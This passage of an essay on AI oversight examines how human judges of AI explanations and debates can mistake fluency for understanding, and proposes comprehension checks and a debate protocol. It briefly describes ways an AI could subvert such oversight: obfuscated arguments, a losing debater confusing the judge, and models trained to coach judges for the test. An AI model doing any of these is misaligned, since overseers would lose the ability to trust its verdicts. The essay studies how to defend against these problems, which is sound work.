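Questions might still help in some cases, even though the probing questions failed. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the shoe company ASICS, participants read that he had co-founded Nike and then saw the question "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" Someone who doesn't know the connection can't work it out by reflecting. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people became better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI phrased its explanations as questions. In that experiment,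 the flaw was in the text people were reading, so a question could direct them to it.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They liked the distracting style best, though its effect on accuracy was not significant, and ranked the plain fact in the middle. In the study of AI plans, people also preferred the less effective questions. A company that chose safeguards by user satisfaction would probably choose poor ones. Two-sided explanations may be a better style, but the evidence for them is also limited.

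### Testing understanding before a verdict counts

The remedies so far are meant to change judges. An overseer could instead test which judges have understood the explanation. Before a verdict counted, the judge would have to predict the outcome of a new case or answer a question that the explanation did not cover.

*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a study of tasks set after explainer videos, notes that educators are commonly advised not to leave learners alone with an explanation, because it may give them an illusion of understanding. Testing people and telling them the result may also lower how well they think they understand, even if they wouldn't notice their gaps by writing, as it did for the online workers in the loan study by Chromik and colleagues.

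A good question is one that judges will answer wrongly if they believe a wrong explanation. Suppose the ice floating in the bathtub has a steel ball frozen inside it. A judge who thinks that the ice above the waterline "has to go somewhere" will predict that the tub overflows when the ice melts. But the water level falls, for the same reason that the pool's level fell when the paddler put the rock into the water. Asking the judge to repeat the explanation would not reveal the mistake.

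Someone has to know the answer to a check question, but overseers need judges for questions they can't answer themselves. Asking for a prediction sometimes avoids this problem because the answer can be found by observation, for example by melting a block of ice. A judge of a computer program can predict what it will do with an unusual input and then run it. A wrong prediction shows that the judge has misunderstood something, though a single run doesn't show that the program is correct. For a new proof or a plan for an experiment, the check may have to use a smaller, solved problem of the same kind, and a judge who understands the small problem may still misunderstand the large one.

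Such a check would probably select better judges, since knowledge of the task was associated with better discrimination in Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment, but it would not necessarily select less lenient ones.

Check questions that test judges' understanding can take up a lot of time. In a hypothetical set of 100 verdicts, each verdict takes 10 minutes. Forty come from judges who understand the matter and are right 90% of the time, and 60 come from judges who don't and are right half the time. A check question with two options takes two minutes, and an open one takes four. Judges who understand answer either kind correctly 85% of the time. The others guess correctly half the time on a two-option question and 5% of the time on an open one.

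| Check | Verdicts that count | Share of these that are right | Minutes per verdict that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66% | 10 |
| One two-option question | 64 | 71% | 19 |
| Three two-option questions, all answered correctly | 32 | 81% | 50 |
| One open question | 37 | 87% | 38 |

A single two-option question is hardly worth asking, because half of the judges who don't understand pass by luck. The two-option follow-up question that Carro and colleagues asked after their debates would have discarded many verdicts almost at random. An open question works far better, but someone has to mark the answers, and using it discards 34 right verdicts along with 29 wrong ones.

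An overseer could instead spend 30 minutes per case on three of these judges and take a majority vote. If the judges made mistakes independently, the vote would be right 73% of the time, and every case would get a verdict. The check is the better choice when a wrong verdict does much more harm than a missing one, or when the judges are likely to share the same mistake. It can work better against a shared mistake than the table indicates, because judges who have accepted a false explanation will often answer a well-chosen question wrongly instead of guessing.

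Counting a verdict only when the judge passes the test would also change what models learn if developers train them on these verdicts. Training could reward a model for teaching the judge properly, but also for coaching the judge for the test. Developers would need to take the questions from a source the model can't predict and change them regularly.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires every submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it added the requirement because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) writes that works done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers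 at major conferences, are becoming more frequent.

There are no data yet on whether the rule works. It tests authors rather than the reviewers who decide on the papers, and authors can rehearse a video, unlike an answer to an unexpected question. A polished video might even make reviewers overestimate their understanding, as the fluent speaker on calico cats did with students.

### A comprehension check within a debate

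In a debate, the two AI systems can supply the answers to the check questions. The judge only has to say what each debater's argument implies would happen in a new case, not what would really happen.

1. The debaters argue in the usual way.
2. An outside source supplies a new case, and each debater privately records what its own argument predicts.
3. The judge says what each debater would predict and why.
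4. If the judge gets one wrong, that debater has a short turn to clear up the misunderstanding, and the judge tries another case.
5. If the judge fails again, the question goes to an expert. Otherwise the judge gives a verdict, and it counts.

In Irving and Askell's trial on theoretical computer science, a wrong prediction would have shown the honest debater that the judge had misunderstood the question.

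When the debaters predict different outcomes and the case is easy to test, someone should test it, because the result is evidence about who is right. The comprehension check is for other cases. It can show that the judge understood both arguments, but not that the judge knows which one is true. It also wouldn't help against obfuscated arguments, which can mislead a judge who understands every step.

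If a failed check cancelled the verdict, a debater with a weak case could escape defeat by confusing the judge. Sending the question to an expert instead removes much of that temptation, provided that the expert is harder to confuse. But the debates Carro and colleagues used were only about 600 words long, so explaining two predictions could take the judge as long as reading the debate. Judges would also fail most often on the hardest questions, so experts would receive the questions that debate is supposed to spare them.
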